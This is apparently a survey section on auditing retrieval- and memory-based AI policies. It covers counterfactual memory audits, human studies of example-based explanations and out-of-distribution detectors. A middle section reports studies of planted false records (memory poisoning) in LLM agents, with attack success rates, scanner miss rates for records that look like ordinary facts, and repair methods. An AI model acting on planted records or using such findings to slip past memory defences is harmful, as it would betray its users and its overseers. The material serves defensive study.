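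Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap between average and reliable performance in language models. They wrote 40 tasks and paired each one, without changing its wording, with four stored histories. Depending on the history, the correct choice was to use the memory, ignore it, update it or ask the user. With the simplest prompt, Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly 44.0% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B 54.8%, but both models rarely got all four versions of a task right. The models only had to name the right choice, not act on it.

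### Applying the audit to retrieved cases

The robot policies in the Counterfactual Memory Audit store information from the current episode and do not search a library of past cases, so their scores do not indicate how often a retrieval-based policy would pass. The method also works for retrieval-based policies and is easier to use there, because an auditor can edit the retrieved cases directly instead of staging two physical histories.

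It becomes harder to determine the right action, though. In Put Back, the history determines the correct tray. Changing B's default to a repayment changes the evidence about the applicant at (31, 6), but not whether that applicant will repay. The auditor has to decide in advance how each altered record should affect the decision.

For a novel input, changing a stored case may rightly leave the decision unchanged. Suppose the lender compares average values using exponential weights, and the auditor changes F's repayment to a default. The estimated value of a loan to the applicant at (300, 150) falls from about 1 to about −5, and the lender refuses the loan. F completely determines this decision even though it is 258 units away from the applicant. Strong influence is desirable from a close case but a warning sign from a remote one, so an audit should record each case's distance beside its influence.

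### Planted false records

People may also add false records to an agent's memory to change what it does. Experiments on this provide further evidence of how records influence decisions, because the researchers know which record they added and what behaviour it should cause.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on later tasks that were either related or unrelated to a planted record. The table gives the range across models.

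| | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| System retrieved the record for an agent task | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent acted on the record once it was in the prompt | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Record affected a conversation once it was in the prompt | 42–85% | 0–6% |

A record's influence fell sharply when the task was unlike it, even when the record was in the prompt. A language model can disregard a record that does not fit, whereas a policy that averages its neighbours' actions has to use them even when the neighbours are very different from the present case. Being able to disregard records limits the damage a bad one can do on a novel task. The drop in influence fits Xiong and colleagues' finding that agents follow their records less closely when the records are unlike the present task.

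*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over long series of tasks. With four of them, the agent showed the planted behaviour in about a quarter of the tasks for which it had retrieved the planted record, and with the fifth in 14%. Stronger planted records raised these shares to between 29% and 64%. They had less effect on tasks in other domains. They also had less effect when the memory already held a long history of harmless conversations, with the planted behaviour appearing in at most 5.3% of later tasks. These rates vary too much for an auditor to infer from a retrieval log how likely a record is to have affected the action.

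Existing defences miss many planted records. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, tested four tools that scan incoming text for malicious instructions. The best caught 67.7% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84% of the harmful inputs with obvious signs but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience, and adapting it to this kind of attack did not help. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 6% of its flags would be correct if one input in a thousand were harmful.

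Instructing the agent to distrust outside content also worked unevenly. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, one set of instructions kept two models from storing any planted records about the user's preferences or the assistant's behaviour. Another model still stored 65% of them after the researchers adapted the attack to the defence.

Reading a plausible false record may not be enough to identify it, but knowing where it came from could help. Dash and colleagues recommend storing the source of every entry when the agent writes it, so that the system can down-weight or quarantine entries from untrusted sources. They did not test this, and it would do little about errors that an agent stores from its own runs, because their source would look trustworthy.

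### Reducing the weight of suspect records

A system can reduce the influence of a false record in its memory instead of deleting it. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give every record a weight that multiplies its similarity score. Their method adds a little random noise to each embedding and measures how stable the record's position is. It gradually lowers the weights of records that look abnormal and raises the weights of stable records that have been useful.

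On a health-records agent using GPT-5.4-mini, this defence cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 100% to 2.1% and raised accuracy on ordinary questions from 70.8% to 85.0%. With four other defences, the attack's success rate was between 65% and 100%. This defence keeps the suspect records in memory, where an auditor can still examine them.

However, this rule could make the agent lose its only case for a rare situation, just as deleting rarely retrieved records could. A record recovers weight only if it is both stable and useful enough. At the best setting for the health-records agent, a record with a usefulness score of zero would lose a third of its weight each cycle, even if nothing about it looked suspicious.

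### Tracing and undoing the effects of a bad record

Lowering a record's weight or deleting it does not undo what the agent has already concluded, done or stored because of it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, developed a repair method called dependency-guided rollback. It starts after someone has identified the faulty memory and works as follows:

1. Build a graph from the agent's logs that links each memory to the claims citing it, and those claims to later plans, actions, answers and new memories.
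2. Follow the links forward from the faulty memory. A step that merely happened later does not count as affected.
3. Keep any affected claim, plan or memory that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. Delete the faulty memory, quarantine new memories that repeat its false details and have no other support, and mark unsupported steps as invalid.
5. Rerun only the invalid steps that the final answer needs, then write a new answer.

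Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults included false, outdated and corrupted memories, and memories about the wrong user. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent then answered correctly and, among those, how often the failure returned when the agent received the same request again.

| Repair | Right answer | Failure returned | Model calls per case |
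|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every retrieved memory | 34.0% | 43.1% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 4.0 |
| Language model decides what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 9.8 |
| Rollback, rerunning only what the answer needs | 85.3% | 26.6% | 5.7 |
| Rollback, rerunning all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 24.0 |

Rollback produced the most correct answers, but its repairs were less likely to last than the language model's. Combining the two columns, about 63% of rollback's cases were right both times, compared with 68% for the language model and 78% for the version that reran everything. The failure returned most often in cases with outdated memories, recurring in 78% of those that rollback had repaired. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several false memories, rollback recovered 68.0% and the next best method 54.0%. The failure returned in only 5.9% of the cases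 that rollback recovered from this set.

The check for other support is lenient, because one unaffected source is enough to pass. Suppose a lending agent followed an unjustified rule in 20 refusals, and each refusal also cited the applicant's credit report. The graph would connect the rule to all 20 refusals, but the method would keep them all, even if the credit reports did not justify them. In the 150 artificial cases, 141 of the 143 memories that the agent had derived from affected ones passed this check, and the method quarantined none. The method therefore repaired the memory mainly by deleting the known faults and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

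The method also needs complete provenance logs, which record every memory that the agent read and every source behind each claim, plan and action. If a link is missing, the method can overlook a contaminated step, and a false link can make it discard sound work. Even a complete log contains only the sources that the agent cited, and Abbas and colleagues' results show that a cited source may have had no influence. An uncited memory may also have affected a decision, and the graph would have no link to it. For an important decision, an auditor could test a link directly by rerunning the step with only the memory altered, which takes at least one more model call each time.

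## Studies with people: judging a decision from the cases behind it

Even if a log is complete and the logged cases caused the decision, a person still has to read them and judge whether the decision was right. Some studies ask how convincing people find the cases, some ask people to predict the system's answers, and some count how many wrong answers people notice. Only the last two measures bear directly on auditing, because a convincing case behind a wrong decision makes an auditor's work harder.

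### Convincing cases

Few researchers have tested case-based explanations on people. Gates and Leake found human studies for only five of the 16 projects they examined in their 2021 survey, *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*. They believe Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey ran the first in 2003. In that study, 37 participants read predictions of whether pub drinkers were over the legal limit for driving. Each prediction came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation, and the participants found cases more convincing than rules.

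Gates, Leake and Wilkerson (*Cases are King*, 2023) returned to this task with records of 85 real drinkers. Each of 89 participants saw 12 predictions, about half of them wrong, without being told which. Every prediction came with the nearest case, shown alone, with a table of similarities and differences, with the same comparison in words, or beside the closest case with the opposite result. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well the explanation helped them assess the system's decision, how convincing it was, and whether they would trust the system in future.

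All three ratings varied with whether the prediction was correct. Convincingness and trust also varied with how similar the nearest case was. The results suggest that people gave lower ratings to wrong predictions and to less similar cases, which would help auditors, but Gates and colleagues decline to state the direction firmly.

Adding the closest opposing case lowered the ratings by roughly 0.25 to 0.4 points. The researchers had expected it to help people see where the nearest case stops applying, and they count the lower ratings against it. For an auditor, though, a lower rating may be the right response. The voting lender approved the applicant at (31, 6), whose nearest approved case is 1.0 away and whose nearest refused case is 14.3 away. Someone who sees both cases can tell that approval fits much better. For the applicant at (300, 150), the nearest approved case is 258 away and the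 nearest refused case is 269 away, so approval fits only slightly better. Someone who sees only the approved case cannot tell how small the difference is.

A drop in ratings is useful only if it is larger for wrong decisions than for right ones, and the study did not report whether it was. Gates and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which opposing cases helped when people already thought a recommendation was wrong, but had little effect overall.

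Revealing the retrieval process made no detectable difference to participants' ratings. Some participants entered all the details of a drinker at once, while others answered a series of questions that narrowed the search to the nearest case. Gates and colleagues find this encouraging for systems with learned similarity measures, because people may find a decision just as well explained when the measure is opaque. The result is also a warning for auditors, because people who are equally satisfied whether or not they can see how the system found a case may also be satisfied with cases from a bad embedding.

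 The participants were an unusual group, since 90% had a background in science or engineering, and the task needed only everyday knowledge.

Explanations based on past cases do not always persuade people. Dodge (2022), in *Position*, cites two studies that compared four styles of explanation for decisions about people, such as loans and predictions of reoffending. In both, explanations by similar cases scored worst on measures such as fairness. A participant in one study objected that the system had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom barely more than half had reoffended. An auditor should raise this kind of objection, and seeing the cases made it possible. For 16% of the test data in that study, fewer than half of the identical people had the label that the system predicted.

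Dodge argues against using cases to explain a system unless it is a nearest-neighbour method or something similar, because cases misdescribe how other systems decide. That objection largely does not apply to the voting lender, but Dodge's other objections do, including that distance means little when important features are missing and that showing real cases can expose private information.

### Predicting the system's answers

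A person who can predict a system's answers has some idea of where it will fail. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could predict the answers of an image classifier that decided whether a picture was about baseball. For each of 60 images, 149 online participants gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual answer. After the first 20 images, one group also saw each image's four nearest neighbours.

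| Average correct predictions out of 20 | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First block (neither group saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second block | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third block | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The gain of 1.5 images in the last block is statistically reliable. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images in every block, so a participant who always predicted that it would be right would have scored 14. Participants scored barely above 14 with neighbours and below 14 without them.

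Neighbours helped people most when they belonged to the category that the classifier chose, and tended to mislead them when most belonged to the other category. Glasgow and colleagues picked many images with mismatched neighbours, so the average gain might be larger on ordinary images. The neighbours were only a rough guide to how the classifier decided. The researchers found them on a two-dimensional map that compressed 4,096 features, while the classifier used a vote among decision trees, not among neighbours.

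Seeing the neighbours also made people less accurate at labelling the images. Participants without them labelled about 98% of the images correctly throughout. The other group started at 98.9% but fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared. On one image, only 56% of them gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who saw the image alone. In an audit, a reviewer who sees the retrieved cases first may therefore no longer give an independent opinion. Having reviewers record their own decision before they see the cases could guard against this, although the study did not test it.

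### Noticing wrong answers

In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), Kenny, Ford and colleagues ran three studies in which people judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits. Some participants were also shown similar digits from the training data. Seeing these examples made wrong answers seem less wrong but did not increase trust in the system. Trust fell as errors became more common, starting at an error rate of about 3%.

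*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect on errors in two experiments with 349 people in total. Participants still recognised them as errors, but a misread digit is easy to spot. A similar shift could matter more when the right decision is less obvious.

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, made the task harder by adding digits from Kannada, an Indian script the participants did not know. All 96 participants saw three neighbours with each of the system's answers, 43% of which were wrong. Excluding undecided ratings, participants identified 77% of the errors with familiar digits but only 43% with Kannada ones. They spent about 15 seconds on an error in either script, and rated the neighbours for the Kannada errors as fairly helpful (3.7 out of 5).

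Seeing neighbours did not make up for missing knowledge, but because everyone saw them, the experiment cannot show whether they helped or hurt. People who know a script know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different digit, and three examples do not teach that. An auditor who examines a decision on a novel input may have the same difficulty, even with long experience of ordinary inputs.

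Natural adversarial images are unaltered photographs that a classifier mislabels although people easily recognise what they show. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, used them alongside ordinary photographs in an experiment with 160 people. For each of 89 images, participants chose which of two labels the classifier had given. Some saw four examples, two for each label, some saw a map highlighting the regions that influenced the classifier's output, and others saw both or neither. The table shows the approximate share of correct predictions for a typical participant, converted from the paper's regression results.

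| Image | No explanation | Examples | Highlighted regions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, classifier right | 97% | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| Ordinary, classifier wrong | 27% | 32% | 44% | 39% |
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would choose the same label they would. Examples weakened that assumption a little, and highlighted regions weakened it more. According to the paper, highlighting helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial images, but the paper's coefficients imply a ratio between two and three. Guessing between the two labels would score 50%, so even the best explanation only brought people up to chance on the classifier's errors.

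An algorithm that knew the classifier's answer chose the examples to teach people that answer, rather than choosing nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours might therefore do worse, though nobody tested them here.

### When all the neighbours support the answer

A classifier that confuses two similar birds will usually retrieve pictures in which the two look alike. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) studied how this affects people who have to accept or reject the classifier's answer. Each of their 709 online participants judged answers for 30 images, either of birds or everyday objects. Each group of about 60 people worked with one classifier and one kind of explanation, and about half of the answers were wrong.

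The plain explanation showed up to five neighbours from the class the classifier chose. Another kind added boxes around the five parts of the image, such as the head or a wing, that best matched parts of each neighbour. The table gives the results for birds with the more successful of two matching methods.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
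| None | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Plain neighbours | 33.2% | about 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matched parts | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

Plain neighbours made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and left their overall accuracy about the same. In one example, all four people who saw plain neighbours accepted the wrong flycatcher species, while all three who saw matched parts rejected it. The boxes themselves seem to have helped, because people who saw the same neighbours without them scored 65.7%.

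The best explanation depends on how common errors are. Suppose a classifier is right on 85 of 100 birds and people behave as they did in the study. People shown plain neighbours would reject 5 of the 15 wrong answers and 3 of the 85 right ones. People shown matched parts would reject 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones. They would therefore judge about 87% of the answers correctly with plain neighbours and 81% with matched parts. An auditor may still prefer matched parts, since missing an error is often worse than rechecking a right answer.

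For everyday objects, by contrast, people with no explanation did best, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for those shown plain neighbours and 77% to 79% for those shown matched parts. The boxes made no significant difference. Each group judged different images and a different classifier's answers, so some of the gap may come from these differences. Most people can also recognise an everyday object without help, so an explanation can mislead them more easily than it can inform them.

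Another remedy is to show cases that support other answers. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 people to judge a bird classifier's answers. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the classifier's top class, and the other 27 saw one neighbour from each of its five most likely classes.

| Neighbours shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
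| Five from the top class | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| One from each of the top five classes | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

People also became more suspicious of right answers, but suspicion alone does not explain the ten-point gain. They rejected wrong answers 13 percentage points more often than right ones when shown neighbours from the top class, and 29 points more often when shown neighbours from five classes, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the mixed set. The study had no group without neighbours, so it shows only that the mixed set was better than the usual one. The result supports the idea that the lower ratings for opposing cases in the pub study could be a good sign, although no experiment has measured both effects together.

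A retrieval-based policy could offer similar evidence by showing the closest case for each available action. Neural Episodic Control already retrieves neighbours for every action before choosing one. A robot that can move in any direction has no short list of alternatives, so its designers would have to decide which movements differ enough to show.

### Clinicians and other professionals

Most of these participants were members of the public, whereas an auditor would usually know the field. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham tested a system that advised on patients with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. With each recommendation, the system showed a past patient's case, a text on the relevant similarities and differences between the two patients, and an estimate of its confidence. Practitioners found the system more useful with these explanations.

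Gates and Leake report that 106 experts took part in one study of this system and 14 in another, where they judged whether the nearest patient or a specially selected one better explained the decision. The experts tended to favour the selected patients, who were closer to the boundary between admission and discharge. This makes sense because if a hospital admitted a slightly healthier child, that is a stronger argument for admitting this one. However, the experts were rating explanations, and a well-chosen precedent can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

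More recent evidence favours explanations that point to details. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the image at hand than with those based on typical examples. This agrees with the results for matched bird parts and highlighted regions. The radiologists were largely unaware of the explanations' influence, which suggests that asking reviewers whether an explanation swayed them is a poor check.

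Professional training does not prevent overreliance. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians about written and visual explanations of diagnoses, and half of them trusted false ones. Experience may offer some protection, since *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin conditions in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. It also notes that almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. These findings concern explanations in general, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations that show similar patients.

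Experts use cases in their own reasoning. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts who wrote their own explanations often listed the symptoms and added that the patient was a good example of the disease. They also frequently ruled out other diagnoses, yet gave low scores to the system's explanations that did the same. As in the pub study, people seem to undervalue evidence about alternatives. The experts also wanted to know how uncertain each prediction was, which a list of similar patients does not show by itself.

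### Adapted actions, long tasks and novel inputs

Nearly all of these experiments concern one label for one image or short record. Gates and Leake point out that none of the data sets in the human studies they surveyed involved adaptation, so participants never had to work out how a past solution became a new one. Working this out is a central difficulty when auditing a robot that blends hundreds of movements or a language model that reads four past runs.

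Long tasks are also harder to review, because an agent may take a reasonable first step from a good precedent and then follow one that no longer fits. A reviewer would have to notice where this happened, and people who judge 30 separate birds get no practice at that. They also know that many of the answers are wrong, whereas a reviewer of a reliable system might see hundreds of sound decisions before the first bad one.

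Truly novel inputs are just as rare in these studies. The Kannada digits were new to the participants but not to the network, and the natural adversarial images showed familiar objects. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested their classifiers on images that differed from the stored ones, but did not show those images to participants. Both classifiers in the table used the same embeddings, and the nearest-neighbour version took a vote among 20 stored images.

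| Test images | Standard network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.1% | 74.8% |
| Artworks and similar renditions | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 24.7% |
| Photographs altered to fool classifiers | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Photographs with a patch designed to look like a toaster to the network | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Retrieval helped slightly on most of the altered images, but both classifiers got about three quarters of the sketches wrong. A person would recognise many of those sketches at once and could overrule the classifier without looking at the neighbours. A person reviewing loan applications can't recognise the right answer that way, so they depend more on the neighbours and their distances. An experiment could test whether showing those distances leads people to reject more of the wrong approvals.

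## Detection tests: methods that flag inputs unlike the stored cases

A reviewer may overlook a distance of 258, but a program can compare every distance with a threshold and raise an alarm before the policy acts. The lookup-table robot policy did this. How useful these alarms are depends on the score they use, the threshold and how rare novel inputs are.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, describe the basic detector. It works in four steps:

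1. A neural network turns the input into an embedding.
2. The detector divides the embedding by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. It measures the straight-line distance to every stored embedding and takes the k-th smallest.
4. If that distance exceeds a threshold, it flags the input as novel.

An engineer sets the threshold by computing the same distance for familiar inputs and picking a value that accepts most of them, usually 95%. This requires no examples of novel inputs. Using the distance to the k-th nearest case instead of the nearest protects against stray cases, since one stray case near a novel input shrinks only the smallest distance. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 with 50,000 stored images.

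Suppose the six-case lender uses k = 2 and skips the second step. Each stored case is between 14.6 and 35.4 units from its second-nearest other case, so a threshold of 35.4 flags none of the six. The detector passes the applicant at (31, 6), who has a distance of 1.4, and flags the one at (300, 150), who has a distance of 269.

The second step, dividing by length, would undo this because it leaves only the ratio of debt to income. The same procedure then gives a threshold of 0.44 and a distance of 0.17 for the applicant at (300, 150), who passes. Normalising helped with the image embeddings that Sun and colleagues tested, but an auditor should check what it discards.

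Most tests of detectors use two measures. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95%, is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. An FPR95 of 30% means the detector catches 70% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

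Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested the detector on five other image sets. Its average FPR95, the share of novel images it accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones, was 29.2%. Contrastive training, which pulls together the embeddings of images from the same category, lowered this to 11.1%. But when the novel images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other kinds of object, the detector with contrastive training still accepted 38.8% of them.

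### Mahalanobis distance, trust scores and neighbour agreement

Mahalanobis distance compares an input with the centre of each group of stored embeddings and takes account of how much the group varies in each direction. For an embedding e, a group centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the coordinates vary separately and together, the novelty score is

score = min over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

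Suppose a lender's customers form one group in which income and debt have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant whose income and debt are both one standard deviation above average has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1.1 from the group's average. If the applicant's debt is instead one standard deviation below average, the squared distance is 10, because that combination is rare. Straight-line distance in standard deviations would rate the two applicants as equally unusual.

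Mahalanobis distance assumes that each group forms a bell-shaped cloud, which Sun and colleagues found was false for their embeddings. Without contrastive training, its average FPR95 was 37.9%, compared with 29.2% for the k-th neighbour. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five image sets. It accepted 9% of pictures of house numbers, compared with 28% for the k-th neighbour, but 84% of pictures of places, compared with 48%. It is also less helpful in an audit because it compares the input with group averages, so it does not identify any stored case.

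A trust score is the distance from an input to the nearest stored case whose decision differs from the policy's, divided by the distance to the nearest case whose decision matches it. The voting lender approves the applicants at (31, 6) and (300, 150), whose scores are 14.3 and 1.04. A score near 1 is a warning that the applicant may be on the boundary between approvals and refusals, or may be far from every stored case. The ratio approaches 1 as both distances grow because they cannot differ by more than the distance between the two cases.

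Neighbour agreement is the share of the k neighbours whose decision matches the policy's. It is two out of three for both applicants, so it does not reveal that one of them is novel. Agreement measures conflict among the retrieved cases, and neighbours from a single cluster can all have the same decision even when the input is far from them.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration can set the threshold for any of these scores. An engineer sets aside n familiar inputs not used to build the detector and ranks their scores from lowest to highest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

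*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs with α = 5%. The threshold's position among the scores, in ascending order, is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so it is the highest of the 19 scores. If the next successful run is exchangeable with those 19, meaning that every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, it has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the highest score of the 20 and causing a false alarm.

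The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have collected. Any one set has about a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving a true rate above 10%. A lender with only six calibration cases could not guarantee a rate below one in seven. Some systems skip the correction for small samples. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, skips it and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

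The guarantee covers only false alarms on familiar inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it while catching only 5% of novel inputs. The guarantee also fails if familiar inputs change after calibration. For example, if inflation raises every applicant's income and debt, more and more ordinary applicants will score above the lender's threshold.

### Most alarms are false when novel inputs are rare

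Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a detector flags 80% of the novel inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 80 novel inputs and 495 familiar ones, so a flag raises the probability that an input is novel from 1% to about 14%. The other 20 novel inputs are among the 9,425 that pass, so an input that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being novel.

Even if the detector caught all 100 novel inputs at this threshold, it would still raise 495 false alarms, and only 17% of its alarms would be right. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5% and the detector still caught 80 novel inputs, 62% of its alarms would be right, but a detector with a stricter threshold usually catches fewer novel inputs.

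AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common novel inputs are, so neither reveals this problem. An auditor who knows that a detector's AUROC is 95% still needs an estimate of how often the system receives novel inputs, which cannot be obtained from the stored cases.

### Recent tests on images and materials

Detection on standard image tests has continued to improve. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) use information that most detectors discard, such as the strongest response in each channel of a network. Their best combinations averaged an FPR95 of 13.2% on CIFAR-10 with one network design and 17.0% on ImageNet with another. The gains were small when novel images resembled familiar ones.

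In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that one reason novel images that resemble familiar ones are hard to detect is that some stored embeddings have extreme values and are, on average, nearer to those novel images than to familiar ones. Clipping these values lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on such images by 5.7 points. An engineer who uses this method should alter only the detector's copy of the embeddings, because an extreme record may be the policy's only case for a rare situation.

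Training can also make a network's clusters too compact. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each embedding towards the centre of its category. It slightly improved classification but lowered the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the variation that Mahalanobis distance relies on. A drop is plausible, since the penalty encourages something like feature collapse, but the evidence is weak. The comparison used one training run of each version, and the average AUROC with CenterLoss had a spread of 0.85 points over five runs, not much less than the 1.1-point difference. Compactness is not always harmful, since Sun and colleagues found that training that pulled each category's embeddings together improved detection by much more than 1.1 points.

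Another approach measures how much an input would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) alter the input's embedding to produce each of the other possible answers. They average the distances from the original embedding to the altered ones, then divide by the original's distance from the average training embedding. They expect novel inputs to lie closer to the boundaries between categories. The altered embeddings can also help explain to a reviewer why an input was flagged.

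On CIFAR-10, this method was no better than the nearest-neighbour detector, with an FPR95 of 25.8% compared with 24.1%. On CIFAR-100, it was much better, with 13.8% compared with 53.3%. This difference is puzzling, especially as none of the eight rival detectors did much better on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The experiment would be worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

Methods that work on images may fail completely on other kinds of data. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. They held out groups of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, as the novel inputs, which gave 264 combinations of property, network and group. The best detector had an average AUROC of 53.1%, and every detector's median was within one point of the 50% expected from guessing.

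To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on embeddings labelled as familiar or novel. Deployed detectors don't have such labels, so this tests whether the embeddings contain the information needed to tell the two apart. For refractive index and one measure of stiffness, the classifiers averaged 60% and came close to 100% for some groups, so the detectors had missed usable information. For the other three properties, the classifiers did no better than guessing. The networks had discarded the differences between the groups, so no distance measure could recover them.

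These tests show how much the results for one kind of detector can vary:

| Test | Familiar inputs | AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Photographs of 10 kinds of object | 94.6% |
| Stoica and colleagues | Photographs of 100 kinds of object | 82.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Materials | 51.2% |

The third row may be the best guide for robots that average stored actions, because these robots also predict numbers instead of categories and their embeddings don't necessarily form separate clusters. An auditor should still test the detector on the system's own embeddings, using novel inputs chosen for the test.

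### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores cannot solve the problem of detecting inputs from a different source. They mainly criticize detectors built on a network that has learned to sort familiar inputs into categories. Some of these detectors measure whether an input's embedding is far from the stored ones, and others measure whether the network is unsure which category to choose. But an input from a different source may have an embedding close to the stored ones and be categorized with confidence, while a familiar input may have a distant embedding or leave the network unsure.

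In the researchers' simplest example, a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of such pictures correctly. The task did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When the researchers showed it dogs, the dog embeddings largely overlapped with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 53.7%.

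Larger networks have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to separate familiar embeddings from novel ones for four networks trained on ImageNet, much as Yu and colleagues later did for materials. Even this classifier made errors on the harder sets of novel images, which limits how well any detector that uses the same embeddings can perform.

Detectors also fell well short of that limit because most of the numbers in an embedding were irrelevant to the difference. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by over ten points on average. But they chose those directions by looking at the novel images, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. Choosing them therefore requires knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

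Tests based on uncertainty fail for different reasons. A network can be unsure about a familiar photograph because it shows both a desk and a lamp. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks, uncertainty scores had an average false positive rate above 60% at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95). A language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 90% of the examples from two other collections.

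Li and colleagues then tested six remedies.

- **Combining distance with uncertainty** helped on some image sets but not consistently, because both scores fail when the embeddings overlap.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of outside images** improved detection of most kinds of novel object. It also lowered accuracy by over ten points on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.
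- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's own weights** became less useful as training data increased. With enough data this uncertainty vanishes, but novel inputs do not.
- **Adding a category for "anything else"** worked only for novelty like the examples used in training. A network that learned keyboards, porcupines and an extra category of cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles as novel, but not hamsters.
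- **Using larger networks and more data** helped slowly. The largest network, trained on images from across the internet, still had over 5% of error that no detector using its embeddings could remove.
- **Modelling how common each input is** could make detection worse as the model improved.

A small example explains the last result. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally rare, so it cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires comparing how likely an input x is under the novel curve with how likely it is under the familiar one. This ratio is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and 0.0025 at −2. If novel and familiar inputs are equally common, an input of 2 is therefore probably novel, while −2 is almost certainly familiar.

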